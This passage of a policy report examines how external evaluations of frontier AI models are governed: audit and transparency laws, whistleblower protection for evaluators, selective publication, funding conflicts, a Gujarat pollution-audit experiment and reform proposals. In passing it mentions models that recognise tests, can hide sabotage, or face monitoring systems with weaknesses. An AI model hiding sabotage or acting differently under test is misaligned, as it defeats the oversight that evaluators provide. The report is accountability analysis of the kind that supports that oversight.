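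AB 1405 will set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered people may not sell or conduct the kinds of audit it covers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give its report to the audited company, with a signed statement that it followed the law. The digest mentions no duty to publish the report. Members of the public can complain to the agency about an auditor's misconduct, but they would often lack the report they need to recognise it.

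According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, an earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information without written permission, except in listed cases such as a subpoena or a regulator's official inquiry. The digest of the enacted law does not list this restriction among the main provisions. If the law omits it, an auditor's freedom to speak would depend more on its contract.

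### The EU's rules and the White House Accord

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs the Code sends the AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards. The report includes any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The authorities must protect any trade secrets they receive.

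The public gets less, because signatories publish a summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, roughly a danger that could spread widely through society. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Still, this arrangement gives a regulator a fuller account than Illinois does with its redacted audit report.

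The Code also protects some evaluators who publish. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test released models and follow certain rules, including the developer's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. That procedure cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as a disclosure that would materially increase the risk. This limit of about six weeks is roughly half the 90 days common in computer security. Because the promise covers only released models, it would not by itself remove an approval right from a contract for pre-deployment evaluation.

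The White House Accord of September 2026, which President Trump and six technology companies signed, also provides for outside auditors. The Accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to publish what the auditors find. A signatory large enough to fall under SB 315 will still have to publish a redacted audit report in Illinois from 2028.

### What public bodies advise evaluators to disclose

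Government institutes have also begun to advise evaluators on what to include in their reports. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency as the default. It recommends that evaluators explain why they ran a test, how it worked, which model version and settings they used, and how uncertain the result is, and that they disclose their relationship with the developer.

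Much of this would do a developer little harm. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A reader who sees only that another model scored 87 might wrongly conclude that it was better. Once the score is public, the interval reveals almost nothing of commercial value, so a developer would struggle to justify redacting it.

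ISED suggests withholding dangerous information in test questions, methods for breaking safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a future model's training data. These exceptions protect the public or keep the test useful, but none protects a developer's commercial secrets, which SB 53 and SB 315 both list first among the grounds for redaction. An evaluator that followed ISED's advice could therefore breach its NDA.

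ISED's advice on conflicts of interest also does not explicitly ask evaluators to disclose whether the developer read the draft or could have blocked it. An evaluator could disclose a partnership with OpenAI or free model access without revealing that OpenAI had to approve the text. The spirit of the advice would cover a right of approval, since it is part of the evaluator's relationship with the developer, but evaluators would be less likely to overlook an explicit question.

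ISED recommends separate versions of a report for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. A government's version might include details of a jailbreak that would be dangerous to publish. SB 315, by contrast, gives state officials the same redacted audit report that the developer publishes.

*Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more technical advice for automated tests. The network's ten members include Canada, the EU, the UK and the US. *Best Practice* says evaluators should document whether a model's safeguards were on, a detail that OpenAI's summary of AISI's Astra test omitted. It also says that if the model's output shows it recognised a test, evaluators should report this with the results and discuss how it affects the results.

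The network also wants evaluators to keep complete logs, including the model's inputs and outputs, the exact version and the settings. Many of these logs would be confidential under OpenAI's supplier wording, but a second evaluator or a regulator can use them to check a disputed result later if the developer or a court gives them access. This is especially valuable for an unreleased checkpoint, because people outside the developer may be unable to test it again.

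## Whether whistleblower law protects external evaluators

A *whistleblower law* protects people who report wrongdoing or danger, usually by forbidding their employer to punish them. In AI, the debate about such laws has mostly concerned developers' own staff. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). An evaluator's employee usually has no such equity at stake, but these laws may not protect her because the company she wants to report does not employ her.

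Suppose a tester works for a California nonprofit that is evaluating an unreleased model, and both she and the nonprofit have signed the developer's NDA. In the developer's internal files she finds results showing that the model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. In its latest public risk report, the developer claims that none of its models can do this. She raises the matter with the developer, nothing changes, and she considers telling a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist.

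### Dismissal, trade-secret suits and breach of contract

The nonprofit could fire her to save its relationship with the developer. The developer could sue her under trade-secret law if the files describe how it trained the model. It could also sue for breach of the NDA over details with no commercial value, such as the date of a test.

A law against retaliation would let an evaluator claim compensation from the nonprofit that employs her, but if it binds only employers, the developer could still sue her. Immunity from trade-secret claims would end the dispute over the training method, but she could still lose her job, and the developer could still argue that she had broken her contract. If a law made the NDA unenforceable against her, the contract claim would fail, but the trade-secret claim might survive because it does not depend on the NDA.

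US courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a contract that would hide a crime or a serious danger, but an external evaluator cannot know in advance whether a judge would do so in her case.

### California

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, added whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code. Under the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not use a contract to prevent a "covered employee" from reporting information, or retaliate against her for reporting it, if she has reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. She may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem.

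The tester's discovery would probably qualify on both grounds. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the dangers it lists. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer's risk report may have violated it.

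The definition of a covered employee probably excludes people who work for external evaluators. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines the term as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It does not say that the employee must work for the frontier developer, so a lawyer could argue that it includes a nonprofit's risk tester. The rest of the law makes this reading unlikely. For example, developers must inform all covered employees of their rights, through workplace notices or in writing every year, which makes most sense for their own staff.

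The bill's history also suggests that it does not protect external evaluators. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes made to answer opponents of the bill. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the law excludes contractors and does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, even for taking part in a government investigation. It adds that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat her as an employee. An embedded evaluator could try that argument, but a nonprofit's ordinary staff could hardly make it if they test several developers' models.

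California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is more useful to her. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, and SB 53 leaves that right intact. If the nonprofit fired her for telling the attorney general about the false risk report, she would probably have a claim against it. But section 1102.5 covers only violations of law. If the developer had said nothing publicly about the model's abilities, she might have had no violation to report, even if the model was dangerous.

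The remedies in SB 53 are fairly strong for those it covers. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. She can also recover her lawyer's fees.

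Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages, but LawAI believes a whistleblower could win damages by suing. The new section mentions only fees and injunctions, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, which gives LawAI's view some support. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

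SB 53 also lets any member of the public, including the tester, report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most such incidents involve harm that has already happened, so a dangerous test result usually would not count. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The committee's analysis mentions no protection from retaliation or lawsuits for members of the public who report incidents.

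Even a protected report might achieve little. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that involves no violation of law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law protects independent contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of dangers as well as violations of law. But the reports must concern the employer's own practices. A biologist hired directly by a developer could probably rely on the law, but the nonprofit's tester might not, because the tester would be reporting another organisation's conduct. The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, creates new duties, and the biologist could report breaches of them.

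Illinois's general whistleblower law also focuses on the employer's own activities, which could become a problem once SB 315's yearly audits begin in 2028. An employee of an audit firm who told the state that a developer had redacted too much would be reporting on her employer's client.

### The proposed federal act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it does not require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

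The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work. If a nonprofit pays a tester to evaluate a developer's model, the bill would forbid the nonprofit from firing her for whistleblowing. On a plain reading, the developer could still bar her from its offices or sue her, because it does not pay her. A freelance virologist whom OpenAI paid directly could claim protection against retaliation by OpenAI.

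*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) identifies this gap and proposes covering anyone to whom a developer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. The paper also proposes covering organisations and extending the ban on retaliation to any entity whose contract lets it influence the evaluator's work for the developer.

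They cite two precedents for protecting people through several layers of contracts: a 2013 law for employees of federal contractors, and *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court applied a corporate-fraud law to employees of a public company's contractors. Both help the argument that an evaluator's staff deserve protection. But the workers in *Lawson* were suing the contractors that employed them, so the case supports a claim against the nonprofit more directly than one against the developer.

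The tester could report to a regulator, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill also protects employees who raise concerns within their own employer, but this would not cover her conversation with the developer, whose staff work for a different company. She would therefore be better protected if she wrote to a senator than if she asked the developer to fix the problem.

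Someone who suffered retaliation could get her job back, with double back pay, interest and compensation, including legal costs. She would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. But Gitau and colleagues warn that the words "failure to appropriately respond" could let an employer point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection.

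The bill would also prevent contracts from waiving its rights and remedies. Gitau and colleagues infer that an employer could not enforce an NDA against someone who had made a protected disclosure. That inference is reasonable for an employer's NDA, but the bill does not expressly void NDAs, and the tester's rights under it would be against the nonprofit. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, so the nonprofit could argue that disclosing the developer's trade secrets was unlawful.

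Congress had not passed the bill by 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate's version of that bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50–46, as MeriTalk reported in *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for including contractors, but the 2025 bill already includes them. The amendment would help an evaluator's staff only if it defined contractors or employers more broadly than the 2025 bill does.

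Another proposal could affect the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Its sponsors later split up the draft and put its safety rules for the most powerful systems into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a committee hearing in September. That bill would have the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "federalized", according to a sponsor's office cited in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If that displaced SB 53's whistleblower rules, even developers' own staff in California would depend on what Congress put in their place.

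### Trade-secret immunity and the SEC's rule

US federal law gives some protection against trade-secret suits. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), an individual cannot be held liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same protection applies to disclosing a secret in a court filing made under seal.

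The tester could therefore send the attorney general the pages that show the risk report to be false, even if they mention a training method. A member of Congress probably also counts as a government official, though a cautious tester would ask a lawyer. She may show the lawyer the pages too, for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation of law. She could not send them to a newspaper, and the immunity would not cover a report about a danger that broke no law.

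The statute does not stop the nonprofit from firing her, and it refers to trade-secret law, not breach of contract. She could argue that enforcing the NDA would defeat the statute's purpose, but she would have to persuade a court. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that does not mention it loses the right to extra damages and legal fees in a trade-secret suit against the person who signed the agreement, but the NDA remains valid.

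Rule 21F‑17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, forbids anyone to impede an individual from telling SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Because the rule is not limited to employers, it binds the developer as well as the nonprofit. Gitau and colleagues note that the SEC has repeatedly used it against contract terms that could discourage reports, and that the agency does not have to show that anyone stayed silent.

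The rule would help the tester only if the concealment also misled investors. A company might have misled them if it sold shares while hiding a danger likely to cause lawsuits or delay its main product, but probably not if the danger had no foreseeable effect on its finances. The rule protects communications with the SEC, so the tester could not rely on it when writing to a health agency, a legislator or the press.

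### European and British law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive combines protections that US law separates. The AI Act extends the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, such as a developer's failure to assess and reduce a serious risk from its model. The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including those who work under a contractor, so an evaluator's employee in an EU country would have a good claim to coverage. Member states must prohibit retaliation, and anyone who acts against a whistleblower generally has to prove that the report was not the reason.

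The Directive also protects her from liability, including for disclosing trade secrets, if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An NDA cannot waive these rights. She may report directly to the competent authority, and she may go to the press if an earlier report to the authority brought no proper response in time or if she reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger. But the Directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, so a tester who did all her work in California would have trouble using it.

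Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if nobody has broken a law. If the danger comes from another organisation, they may also raise it with that organisation, which the US bill would not protect. They may report to regulators on an official list, each for its own field, and to members of the House of Commons, who are on the same list. Disclosures to the press are protected only under stricter conditions, which are easier to meet if the danger is exceptionally serious.

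The British act protects her from punishment by her employer, and she can claim uncapped compensation in an employment tribunal. It also voids a clause that prevents a protected disclosure, but only in an agreement between a worker and her employer, which the developer's NDA with the tester ordinarily is not. An English court could still refuse to enforce the duty of confidence because disclosure was in the public interest, but she would find out only after the developer had sued.

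The table applies each rule to the nonprofit's tester, assuming that she works where the law applies.

| Rule | Telling a regulator | Telling a legislator | Telling the press | Does it protect the nonprofit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably unprotected, because the developer does not employ her | The same; "federal authority" may not include Congress anyway | Unprotected | No |
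| California section 1102.5 | Protected from the nonprofit if she reports a violation | Protected from the nonprofit if she gives evidence to an official inquiry | Unprotected | No |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Protected from the nonprofit | Protected from the nonprofit if she tells Congress | Unprotected | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | No trade-secret liability for a confidential report of a suspected violation | Probably the same | Unprotected | Probably not |
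| SEC Rule 21F‑17 | Nobody may impede her from telling the SEC | Unprotected | Unprotected | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Protected from retaliation and liability | No specific provision | Protected under conditions | Yes, where relevant |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Protected from the nonprofit if the regulator is on the list | Protected from the nonprofit if she tells an MP | Protected from the nonprofit under stricter conditions | No |

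### The organisation and its access

A nonprofit's director might want to report in the nonprofit's name so that no single employee bears the risk. In the US this could weaken the legal position, because trade-secret immunity and the SEC's rule protect individuals. The developer could sue the nonprofit for breach of contract, and its employees' rights would not give the nonprofit a defence.

The nonprofit is safer if a government demands the information, since at least some of OpenAI's contracts allow disclosures required by law. A congressional committee or a state attorney general could issue a subpoena, but would first need a reason to ask. The nonprofit could give it a reason by reporting that relevant documents exist, without handing them over, though even that might reveal confidential information.

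The EU Directive extends its protections, where relevant, to legal entities that a whistleblower works for. Its examples of retaliation include cancelling a contract for services early. An EU evaluator could therefore have a claim if a developer ended a test because one of the evaluator's employees had gone to the authorities.

None of these laws clearly requires a developer to invite an evaluator back. Suppose the tester reports in March that the risk report is false, and in September the developer gives its next model to a different evaluator. The developer could say it wanted another kind of expertise, and the nonprofit would have trouble proving otherwise. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. Even if Congress extended that presumption to evaluators' access, the developer's September decision would fall outside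 the 90 days.

The developer could also ask the nonprofit to remove the tester from the project. The nonprofit might keep her on full pay and give her other work, which would look less like punishment than firing her would. But she would lose access to the model, and her colleagues would learn that people who report can be taken off their projects.

### Contract clauses that could fill the gap

Developers could give evaluators most of the missing protection by contract. The main clause would let an evaluator and its staff give a government body any information they reasonably believe shows a serious danger to the public, even if no one has broken a law. It would have to override the rest of the contract, including any approval right, and name the organisation as well as its employees. The developer would also promise not to bring trade-secret or contract claims over such a report.

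A developer could reasonably worry that an agency would leak its secrets. To reduce this risk, the contract could list the agencies that may receive the information and require the evaluator to mark it as confidential. California already exempts whistleblower reports to its attorney general from public-records requests. The developer might also want to hear about the problem before the agency does, which is reasonable if the contract sets a short deadline and makes an exception for emergencies.

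Going public is harder to agree on, because a developer cannot recover a secret once a newspaper has printed it. Gitau and colleagues propose legal conditions for going public that could also be used in a contract. A whistleblower could do so if official or internal reports had not led to adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. They would exclude classified information. A contract could also limit the public statement to the danger and the evidence needed to understand it.

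The developer could also promise not to respond to a report by cutting off access during a test or asking the evaluator to remove the person who made it. It could commit to giving the evaluator access to future models for a fixed period, such as every major model over the next two years, and to explaining in writing if it left the evaluator out. A developer could still wait until that period ended to retaliate.

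The people the exception protects would need to be able to see it. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley argues in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive NDAs discourage AI companies' employees from going to the government. A nonprofit's tester could be discouraged in the same way if only her director had read the exception, so the developer's NDA with her should repeat it.

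No known evaluation agreement has an exception for voluntarily reporting a danger. The excerpts OpenAI published contain none, though the full contracts might. Transluce may take concerns to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could help if OpenAI's managers were hiding something from the board. METR may publicly object to Anthropic's redactions but may not reveal what they conceal. If a redacted passage described a biological-weapons test result, METR could warn readers that something important was missing, but it would need Anthropic's permission, a legal demand or a whistleblower law to tell a regulator what it was.

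## Which findings reach the public: selection and the wish for repeat access

When Anthropic redacts a METR report, METR can tell readers that something is missing. Readers get no such warning about a test that a developer never allowed or a report that was never published. Five decisions determine whether a finding reaches the public, and the developer makes or influences most of them.

| Decision | Who makes it | What readers can learn about it |
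|---|---|---|
| Which evaluator to invite | The developer | The evaluator's name, if someone discloses it |
| What to test | The evaluator, within the access and time the developer allows | The tests in the report, but seldom the ones the developer refused |
| What to write | The evaluator | Only the finished text |
| What to remove | The developer, if the contract allows it | The marked gaps or a redaction statement, if there are any |
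| Whether to publish at all | The developer, if it has an approval right; otherwise the evaluator | Nothing, unless they know the evaluation took place |

The first two decisions can affect what the public learns without anyone suppressing a finding. A developer that invites a biosecurity group but nobody who studies deception will have no outside findings on deception to publish, even if it chose the group for good reasons, such as an urgent worry about biological weapons.

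Evaluators also hold findings back for their own reasons. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project starts at the strictest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share it more widely must justify it. This is a sensible precaution against spreading dangerous methods, but a report that a model can hide sabotage is more likely to contain such a method than a report that the model behaved well. Even evaluators with no wish to please a developer could therefore publish a larger share of their favorable findings than of their unfavorable ones.

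*Selective publication* occurs when favourable and unfavourable findings are not equally likely to be published. It can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true.

### Blocked and softened findings in a hundred evaluations

Suppose evaluators complete 100 evaluations of unreleased models, and 30 have adverse results, meaning that the evaluator found a serious danger or a weak safeguard. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a reader's conclusions depend on what happens to the adverse results.

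| Result | Published | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Adverse | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Of the 78 published reports, 15 (19%) have adverse results, when the true rate is 30%. Each report is still accurate about its own model, so blocking publication does the most harm to people who need the overall rate, such as a legislator deciding whether to make evaluations compulsory.

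Of the 22 unpublished evaluations, 15 (68%) are adverse. A reader who knows these publication rates and learns that a particular evaluation went unpublished should raise the estimated chance of an adverse result from 30% to 68%. This is a strong reason for suspicion but not proof, since the other seven were favourable. An evaluation may also go unpublished because the evaluator ran out of time or the developer cancelled the product.

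Now suppose that the final wording of 10 of the 15 published adverse reports is so mild that they read as favourable. The public then sees 73 reports that look favourable and only 5 that are openly adverse. Before the softening, readers could trust every favourable report, but now they have to doubt all 73 because they cannot tell which 10 had adverse findings. A favourable-looking report still lowers the chance of an adverse result from 30% to 14% (10 of 73), but it no longer rules one out.

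The public can learn something from a missing report only if it knows that someone tested the model. Suppose developers also release 278 models that no outsider has tested, and 30% of these would have done badly. The public then sees 300 models without a report and cannot tell which 22 evaluators tested. The chance of a bad result in this mixed group is about 33%, so a reader can infer almost nothing from the absence of a report.

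Secrecy around real evaluations has much the same effect. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) limits knowledge of when a non-public model is evaluated, and who developed it, to the researchers directly involved. California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring disclosures about outside evaluators, but these do not cover a model that the developer cancels.

If the public knew whenever an evaluation took place, a developer with a good result would want to publish it so that readers did not suspect a bad one. As more developers published, readers would grow more suspicious of those that did not, and blocking a report would do less to protect a developer's reputation.

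### Why evaluators want to be invited back

Evaluators of unreleased models depend on a few companies and return to the same ones. METR's *Updates* page lists six pieces of work on Anthropic's models, safeguards or risk reports between March and November 2026, and two on OpenAI's. Most of this work relied on access or documents that the public did not have.

A blunt sentence makes one report a little more informative, but if it leads the developer to end the relationship, the evaluator loses all future access. Even an evaluator that isn't greedy may choose a milder sentence because it sincerely believes the public gains more from five further evaluations than from one sharp criticism. An outsider would have trouble telling this calculation from ordinary good judgement, and the evaluator might too.

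The developer usually has the stronger bargaining position. METR can get an unreleased Claude model only from Anthropic, while Anthropic can invite another evaluator. A reader commenting under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The company may need the evaluator more than this suggests, because a credible endorsement has to come from an evaluator people trust. If readers caught METR softening its findings, METR's approval would be less useful to Anthropic too. But this incentive protects readers only against softening they can detect.

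METR has acknowledged the problem more openly than it had to. In the Frontier Risk Report, it wrote that its work relies on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the pilot, including the silent exit and the unflattering claims METR left out.

METR judged the claims it dropped to be weak and beside the point, and any careful author would drop such claims. But METR did not say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. If it cut weak criticisms and kept equally weak compliments, the report would favour the companies even if every sentence in it were defensible. An evaluator that cared only about pleasing the companies would probably not have published the admission. Still, the report's wording is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if METR had no future access to lose.

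### Fees, free tokens and the choice of evaluator

METR tries to limit its dependence on developers by refusing their money. It is funded mainly by donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It has also become stricter about who may donate. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by these employees or at their direction.

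Free model access is harder to give up. METR uses free tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes listed this access among METR's conflicting incentives and noted that several companies provided it even when METR was not conducting a particular evaluation for them. A dispute over one report could therefore disrupt unrelated research. METR could use donations to pay for public models, but donations cannot buy access to unreleased ones.

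Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks developers to pay a fair market price for its evaluations, because it believes a lasting evaluation industry needs paying customers. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and doesn't let staff work on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

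These rules stop a developer from paying more for a better result, but the developer can still hire another evaluator next time. After a harsh report, Apollo could lose a fee and access, while METR would lose only access. But METR has to keep its donors satisfied, and an evaluator without wealthy donors might be unable to work on METR's terms.

Individual employees can have conflicts of interest too. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that assessors may own shares in an AI company they used to work for, or later take a job at a company they have assessed. Apollo's recusal rule covers existing shares but could hardly cover a job offer that an employee hopes for.

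### Evidence of selective publication in AI evaluation

Measuring selective publication requires a list of all completed evaluations and their results, including the unpublished ones. Outsiders cannot compile that list while the evaluations themselves are secret. All 12 partnership reports that METR lists concern OpenAI or Anthropic models, but the public does not know how many evaluations METR carried out to produce them. METR says that xAI has also provided access and tokens, but it lists no report on an xAI model. METR may have used that access only for research, so the absence of a report is not evidence that one was blocked.

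Many findings stay private. Anthropic and OpenAI both received long reports on the weaknesses of their monitoring systems, while the public got short accounts. This is selective publication only if the companies would have released more detail about systems that held up well, and nobody outside the companies can check that.

METR's admission about relationships is the most direct evidence available, but it is limited. It comes from one evaluator and one exercise. It concerns wording, redactions and the right to withdraw, and does not describe a company blocking an adverse report.

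Developers do not block every unfavourable finding. Anthropic itself published Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and METR was able to publish its criticism of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. But these cases cannot show how much developers do block, because adverse findings were published in the invented example too, although half were not.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

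Better evidence comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test what happens when a factory no longer chooses and pays its own auditor.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

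The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The 240 plants in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233 plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

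Engineers also checked a sample of plants in the control group. Auditors in that group reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors made them up. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

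The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come just from finding more honest auditors. The treatment plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

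Reports were also missing in Gujarat, where between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit each year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the control group were not submitting audits, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors can bias their findings in favour of the firm that hires them, and that the same auditors will report more honestly under different rules. AI developers also choose their evaluators and decide whether to invite them again. But the size of the effect in AI cannot be inferred from its size in Gujarat. The Gujarat auditors needed fees from their clients, while METR takes none. The Gujarat auditors also invented numbers, and no comparable fabrication is known among evaluators of AI models. The more plausible danger in AI is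 that an evaluator softens a sentence or omits a test, which is harder to detect than a false reading.

A pollution auditor also measures against a legal limit, so an engineer can return ten days later and check the reading. Two competent AI evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, so accurate audit reports had consequences that AI evaluators' reports often lack.

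Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not tell how much each part contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Assigning auditors at random or paying them centrally might have achieved much less alone. The researchers think auditors' reputations may matter more in markets with only a few firms, as in AI evaluation, though they doubt reputation is enough without oversight.

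### Registering evaluations in advance

Evaluators could make missing reports visible by registering each evaluation before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Each entry would name the developer and the evaluator, list the main questions and planned tests, and give a date for the report. In the invented example, readers would see 100 entries but only 78 reports, and could ask about the other 22.

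An open register would reveal that a new model existed and roughly when it might be released. To prevent this, a government institute or a nonprofit could keep each entry sealed until the model's release or for 12 months, whichever came first. The 12-month limit would stop a developer from hiding an evaluation by cancelling the product, but readers would learn of some missing reports up to a year late.

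The entries should not contain the test questions, because a developer could train its model on them. Evaluators would also need to be free to add tests, since they cannot plan for unexpected behaviour. The extra work need not be large. The UK's AI Security Institute already drafts its reports before it receives a model.

A register would let readers notice that a planned test was missing from the final report, but not that the wording had been softened. If registration were voluntary, a developer worried about a bad result could also avoid evaluators that insisted on registration.

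### Notice when a developer withdraws

A register would also need to record any company that pulled out. The most useful detail would be whether it had already seen the evaluator's findings. A withdrawal in the first week might mean only that the two sides could not agree on security, but one two days after the company received a damaging draft would look much worse.

Readers might treat an innocent withdrawal as an admission of guilt. A developer could reduce the suspicion with a short explanation, but outsiders might be unable to check it. Some companies might therefore refuse to join. That risk is a reason to allow silent withdrawal, but a weaker one once developers have taken part several times and know what to expect.

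### Pooled funding and random assignment

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimate that a top company contributing 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI would pay about $10 million to $50 million, in the same range as the average audit fees of large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and the fund would rotate those who worked with only one company.

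A fund that only paid for evaluations would change little for METR, which already refuses fees. Letting the fund select assessors would matter more, but it would work only if companies promised to admit whomever the fund chose. Companies could also threaten to stop contributing if they disliked the results, which would make the fund cautious. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but need a law.

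The fund could go further and assign evaluators at random, as in Gujarat. An evaluator would have less reason to please a developer, because the developer could not reward it with another invitation or replace it with a more lenient one. The fund would have to draw only from organisations with the right skills, since a group that specialises in biological viruses is a poor choice for testing whether a model can break into computer networks. Some fields may have only two or three such organisations, so a developer would soon be assigned the same evaluator again.

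Random assignment would also expose a developer's secrets to more organisations, and each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems. METR relied on two Anthropic researchers for much of its study of the company's pace, even though it had worked with Anthropic for years. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. In AI, a two-year assignment would give the evaluator time to learn without letting it hope for renewal, if the developer had no say in the evaluator's next assignment.

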